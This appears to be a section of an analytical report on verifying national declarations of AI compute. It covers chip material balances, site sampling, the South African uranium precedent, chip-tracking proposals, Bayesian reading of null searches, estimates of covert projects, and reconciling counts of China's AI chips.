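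States may exaggerate their compute to deter a rival. A government that believes another country could win any race to build more powerful AI may decide not to start one, or may offer better terms in a negotiation. But the exaggerating state would have a reason to understate its compute if an agreement capped it, and a Chinese company with smuggled chips has a reason to understate its own. Whether a declared figure is likely to be too high or too low therefore depends on its intended audience.

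Exaggeration can also provoke the response it was meant to prevent. After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Khrushchev's later boasts helped sustain American alarm, and by 1961 the United States had more operational ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

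## Testing a declaration and combining the evidence

Outsiders can test a declaration directly if the state or developer gives them access to its purchase records, buildings or staff. They can check the declared figures against the records, and visit sites to see whether the chips are at the recorded locations. Access can't rule out hidden computing power, but it can reduce the amount that could be hidden.

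### A material balance for chips

The basic test of the records is a material balance:

$$\text{remainder} = \text{purchases} - \text{retirements} - \text{resales} - \text{declared stock}$$

Purchases here include any chips the actor made itself. If every entry were exact, a complete declaration would leave a remainder of zero. In practice each entry has a standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in it. An invented country might have this balance:

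| Entry | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 1,200,000 | 36,000 |
| Retirements | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Resales | 90,000 | 15,000 |
| Declared stock | 950,000 | 5,000 |
| Remainder | 100,000 | 44,000 |

If the mistakes are independent, the error of the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{36^2 + 20^2 + 15^2 + 5^2} \approx 44 \text{ thousand chips}$$

The remainder is 2.3 times its error. If the declaration were complete, mistakes alone would produce a remainder this large only about 1% of the time, so inspectors would have good reason to ask where the chips went.

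Inspectors should decide how large a discrepancy would lead them to ask questions before they see the result. A threshold of 1.65 standard errors, or 73,000 chips, gives a false alarm in 5% of honest declarations. But a country that hid 73,000 chips would have an even chance of going unnoticed. The hidden stock would have to reach about 145,000 chips, or 12% of all purchases, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing it. If inspectors drew up a separate balance every year for ten years, an honest country would have a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

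Most of the 44,000 comes from the purchases. An analyst who had to infer purchases from a vendor's revenue might have a standard error of about 20%, or around 250,000 chips, and a remainder of 100,000 would be well within that error. Invoices and serial numbers reduce the error and also show which chips are missing. The remainder of 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites is weak evidence, partly because it doesn't account for resales, retirements or chips in transit.

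The balance can't detect a chip that appears in neither the purchases nor the declared stock, because such a chip has no effect on the remainder. Chips smuggled into China are an example. To look for them, inspectors would need the vendor's sales to every country and would have to follow up buyers whose own balances didn't close.

### Sampling chips and sites

Inspectors who visit a declared site can check a random sample of the chips instead of all of them. If 1% of the declared chips are missing or fake, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the site declares 30,000 chips or 300,000.

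Inspectors need to check the chip itself, not just its label. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited an investigation into chip smuggling. According to that investigation, smugglers who knew an inspection was coming deceived inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attaching them to other hardware. Unannounced visits would make this harder, as would reading each chip's identity electronically.

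Finding a site that nobody declared is a different problem. If *d* hidden sites are among *N* candidate buildings and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{N}\right)^n$$

With 5 hidden sites among 500 candidate buildings and 50 inspections, the chance of finding at least one hidden site is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. This formula applies when inspectors can pick the same building twice. If they never do, the chance is 41%, and they would need to visit about 225 buildings to raise it to 95%.

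A state could make its hidden chips harder to find by putting them all in one building, which 50 inspections would find only 10% of the time. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a hidden data centre when they enter it. If they did so only 70% of the time, the 40% chance of detection would fall to 30%.

Better information about where to look helps more than extra visits. Suppose an informant narrows the search to 100 buildings that contain four of the five hidden sites. The same 50 inspections would succeed at least 87% of the time if they were all within that group. But inspectors would miss any site that isn't on the list, and a longer list makes each visit less likely to find one. With 1,325 candidates, the top of the range for data centres above 10 MW worldwide, 50 visits would find at least one of five hidden sites about 17% of the time. With 30,000 candidates, the top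 of the range for those above 0.1 MW, the chance is below 1%.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa shows that a state can convince inspectors that its declaration is complete. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. The inventory included uranium from six nuclear bombs that South Africa had built and taken apart, but South Africa didn't disclose the bombs. Inspectors were already counting this uranium when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons programme in March 1993. They then had to establish whether South Africa had declared all of this uranium.

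The test was a material balance. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount in the natural uranium that goes in must equal the amount in the enriched product and the depleted waste. The first calculations left a discrepancy, which suggested that the plant could have produced more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. Small errors in measuring the waste can cause such a discrepancy. If a plant has 100 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured uranium-235 content shifts the balance by 10 kg.

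South Africa responded by giving inspectors the plant's old operating records, letting them talk to people who had worked in the programme, and allowing them to visit places it hadn't declared. Inspectors reconstructed the plant's output from the records. The IAEA found no sign that anything was missing, and in September 1993 it concluded that the balance was consistent with the declaration.

This was a judgement about consistency, not a proof, and the conditions were favourable. South Africa had already given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it. It had destroyed many documents about the weapons, but the production records survived. The equivalent records for a data centre would be several years of electricity bills, delivery notes, repair records and job logs. A state that expects to make a declaration one day would benefit from keeping these, since inspectors would find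 it hard to reconstruct them later.

### Proposals for finding undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for everything known data centres do and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips spread across many places. The proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

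Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Security features built into the chips would record what the chips do. Devices attached from outside would intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure quantities such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a less robust supplement.

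The technical layers are probably weaker than the others against hidden sites, because a sensor reveals nothing about a chip inspectors have never seen. They are also the least ready for use. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, and the chance of detecting a violation depends heavily on whether they are. If each layer had, for illustration, a 30% chance of exposing a violation and all six worked independently, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, so a small, disciplined team might defeat all three at once. Counting these three as a single layer lowers the chance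 of detection to 76%.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want inspectors to locate every chip at the start and then keep it under observation. Inspectors could do this soon by counting chips in person and installing cameras. In the longer term, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. A reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second can't have come from more than about 150 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. To fake a chip's location, a cheat would have to extract its secret key and use it to reply from a machine elsewhere.

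Once inspectors know where the chips are, a data centre's operator can keep a register of what each chip does to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. For a large fleet, this requires high precision. A fleet of 100,000 H100e provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 10.8 million are enough for about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation. To rule out a secret run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, they would have to account for 98.4% of the chip-hours, or 99.84% in a fleet ten times as large.

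### Tracking chips or looking for data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, secret sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. They suggest inspectors may have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Such a site would draw roughly 5 MW, below the size at which satellite searches have worked reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China, also relies on chip tracking to enforce its limits on the size of training runs.

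Others put more weight on data centres. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), argues that most chips are in data centres whose size and power use make them hard to hide, and that the rest can be found through customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

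The 99% figure looks too high for today's chips. Epoch AI's database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, although a search by outsiders finds less than an honest declaration would contain. More importantly, between a fifth and two-fifths of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet running. Many of those were in warehouses, factories or lorries, where satellites and lists of data centres would miss them.

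Chip tracking has the opposite weakness because it works well only for chips that leave the factory after it begins. Buyers had already received about 20 million H100e of untracked chips by the end of 2025. To account for those, inspectors would have to combine old sales records with a search for buildings that might hold them. An agreement could rely more on tracking over time, as the older chips wear out and newer ones outnumber them.

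### What finding nothing proves

A search that finds nothing is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has hidden 100,000 H100e, and that inspectors would find them 70% of the time if they existed. The inspectors find nothing. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the chips exist is now

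$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 1} \approx 7\%$$

The top line is the chance that the chips exist and the inspectors missed them. The bottom line adds the chance that there was nothing to find. A weaker search changes much less:

| Chance of detection if the chips exist | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% |
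| 95% | 1% | 5% |

The 70% has to describe the inspectors' actual search, against a state that was trying to hide. A detection rate from sites that nobody tried to conceal would be too high. The 70% also applies only to the amount in question, since inspectors who would probably find 100,000 H100e in one place could easily miss ten sites of 10,000 each.

A second search helps only if it could succeed where the first one failed. If an independent method also has a 70% chance of success and finds nothing, the 7% probability falls to about 2%. Looking at the same satellite images again would barely change it.

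Positive findings need the same treatment. If inspectors raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing is hidden, an alarm increases the probability of concealment from 20% to 78%. This justifies another inspection more clearly than an accusation.

### How much a covert project could hide

The most detailed estimate of hidden compute is in a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips to registered data centres and inspect each other's. The supplement estimates how many chips China could keep out of those centres.

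A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, and that China diverts the compute competently, starts a year before the agreement, and avoids giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It is therefore an estimate of what China could do if it tried, and a co-author of the scenario thinks that neither side may try.

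*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by the same co-author, gives a median of roughly 0.5% of the world's compute. At the end of 2025 that would have been about 100,000 H100e, slightly more than at Huawei's Horinger campus. The scenario assumes much more compute worldwide. Readers of the supplement cited a median of 1.5 million H100e before any allowance for detection, which at 0.5% implies a world total of about 300 million. One branch of the scenario gives the covert project only about 500,000.

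Alexander writes that under the plan, inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is three times the median and just above the top of the interval. He may have been giving a pessimistic case. He reports that even with that many hidden chips, the project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

The low median depends heavily on competent American enforcement. Epoch AI's median estimate of chip smuggling, about 3% of the world's compute, is six times the supplement's median share. The two figures are compatible because many smuggled chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare. But American officials failed to stop the smuggling during years of export controls, so an analyst should be cautious about assuming they would do much better under an agreement.

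China has roughly a tenth of the world's compute, so hiding 0.5% of the world total would mean hiding about 5% of its own chips. In the invented material balance above, inspectors could be confident of noticing unaccounted-for chips only if they amounted to at least 12% of purchases. To catch the median project from records alone, the errors in the balance would have to be less than half as large.

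A covert project with a small share of the chips might still be dangerous if it had good algorithms. The scenario requires companies to publish their research, so others can copy it. The co-author estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms and data would reach a covert project, and that stolen models would give it 10% of the progress that comes from training compute. If the two sources matter equally, the project would get 38% of all progress. (The post labels the 67% as the share "defended", but the 38% figure is correct only if 67% is the share that leaks.) The co-author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at around 20%.

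One reader objected that 1.5 million H100e could run at least as many operations per second as more than a million human brains, by a common but very uncertain estimate of what a brain does. A member of the project replied that this is why the plan favours progress through more compute over progress through better algorithms, since a covert project can copy algorithms but not compute. The reader was not satisfied and asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering forbidden algorithms. The reply is a good argument for limiting what leaks, but it doesn't explain what would prevent rediscovery.

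Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, concerns the declared chips. While the agreement lasts, more and more countries and companies accumulate enough compute and software to advance AI very quickly. Davidson argues that a single project that used them secretly could have superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, within a week. He is worried about what this report calls mobilisable compute. If China had a tenth of 300 million H100e, its declared chips would have 20 times the capacity of the hidden 1.5 million. Under the scenario's solution, China's new data centres would be built in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where each owner would destroy its own chips before the neighbouring rival could seize them.

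The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The 0.5% is best treated as a considered guess about one set of policies, not as a general estimate of how much a state can hide.

### Four counts of China's compute

Analysts and officials have produced four national totals for China, which at first seem to fall into two groups:

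| Count | Total | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total | Up to 1.9 million H100e | 31 March 2026 | Capacity in China that officials count |
| Epoch AI, implied | About 2 million | End of 2025 | Legal purchases, Huawei's output and smuggled chips |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | About the end of 2025 | The same, plus smaller Chinese designers and chips rented abroad |
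| ChinaTalk, from workloads | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million) | About the end of 2025 | Chips needed for the work of Chinese users and developers |

Epoch AI's total of about 2 million H100e is calculated from its statement that the 660,000 smuggled H100e were roughly a third of China's compute. Adding the smuggled H100e to the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese buyers gives a slightly lower total of 1.8 million. The range for the workload count reflects only the share of chips in operation, which ChinaTalk puts at between 10% and 30%.

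Most of the difference comes from definitions. ChinaTalk's supply count falls to 1.8 million if it excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch AI's rises to 2.0 million if it includes the output of China's smaller chip designers. On this common definition, the counts differ by only about 10%, because ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is lower.

The official total is for the end of March, three months after the other counts. Chips take about a quarter to install, so those delivered by the end of 2025 should roughly match the capacity running at the end of March. The official total, at up to 1.9 million, is consistent with the other counts if officials used dense ratings. If they used sparse ones, it could be as low as 0.95 million, and about half of the chips in the other counts would be missing from it.

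### When agreement is good evidence

The agreement between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates adds little evidence, because they share sources and assumptions. Both use Nvidia's accounts, the same few analysts for Huawei's output, and smuggling estimates derived from CNAS's. Both also assume that Huawei's 910C runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If it doesn't, each total is too high by roughly 250,000 H100e, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

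A formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *k* estimates are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth as much as

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.1, so the second adds almost nothing. With no correlation they are worth two.

ChinaTalk's workload count uses different evidence from the supply count, but the match between them is weak support. The result depends mostly on the guess that 20% of the chips are operating. ChinaTalk also made both counts, so knowledge of one may have influenced the other.

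The official total is the most independent of the four, since Chinese officials could produce it without American sales records. Its agreement with the other counts is therefore the best evidence in the table. But the official total more than doubled in nine months, probably in part because officials changed what they counted, and this weakens the evidence. A reasonable estimate of the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 is about 1.9 million H100e. Roughly combining the ranges for legal purchases, domestic production and smuggling gives a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.9 million.

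### Stating the result

An estimate like this one needs six items if other people are to use it correctly:

| Item | What to state | China example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which chips, whose, and where | AI chips delivered to mainland China, including smuggled and idle ones but not those rented abroad |
| Date | The day to which the figure applies | 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | The unit, with precision and sparsity | H100e, from dense 8-bit ratings |
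| Interval | A central value and a range with its probability | 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.9 million |
| Largest assumption | The input that could move the result most | About a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light |
| What would change it | Evidence that someone could obtain | A measured detection rate, a test of the 910C at 8 bits, or a ministry statement on sparsity |

For mobilisable compute, the first line should also include the purpose and the deadline. "China could put 1.9 million H100e into one training run" is a different claim from the one in the table and is almost certainly false. The last line should give the direction in which the result would move. For example, if tests showed that the 910C gains nothing at 8 bits, the central estimate would fall to about 1.65 million.
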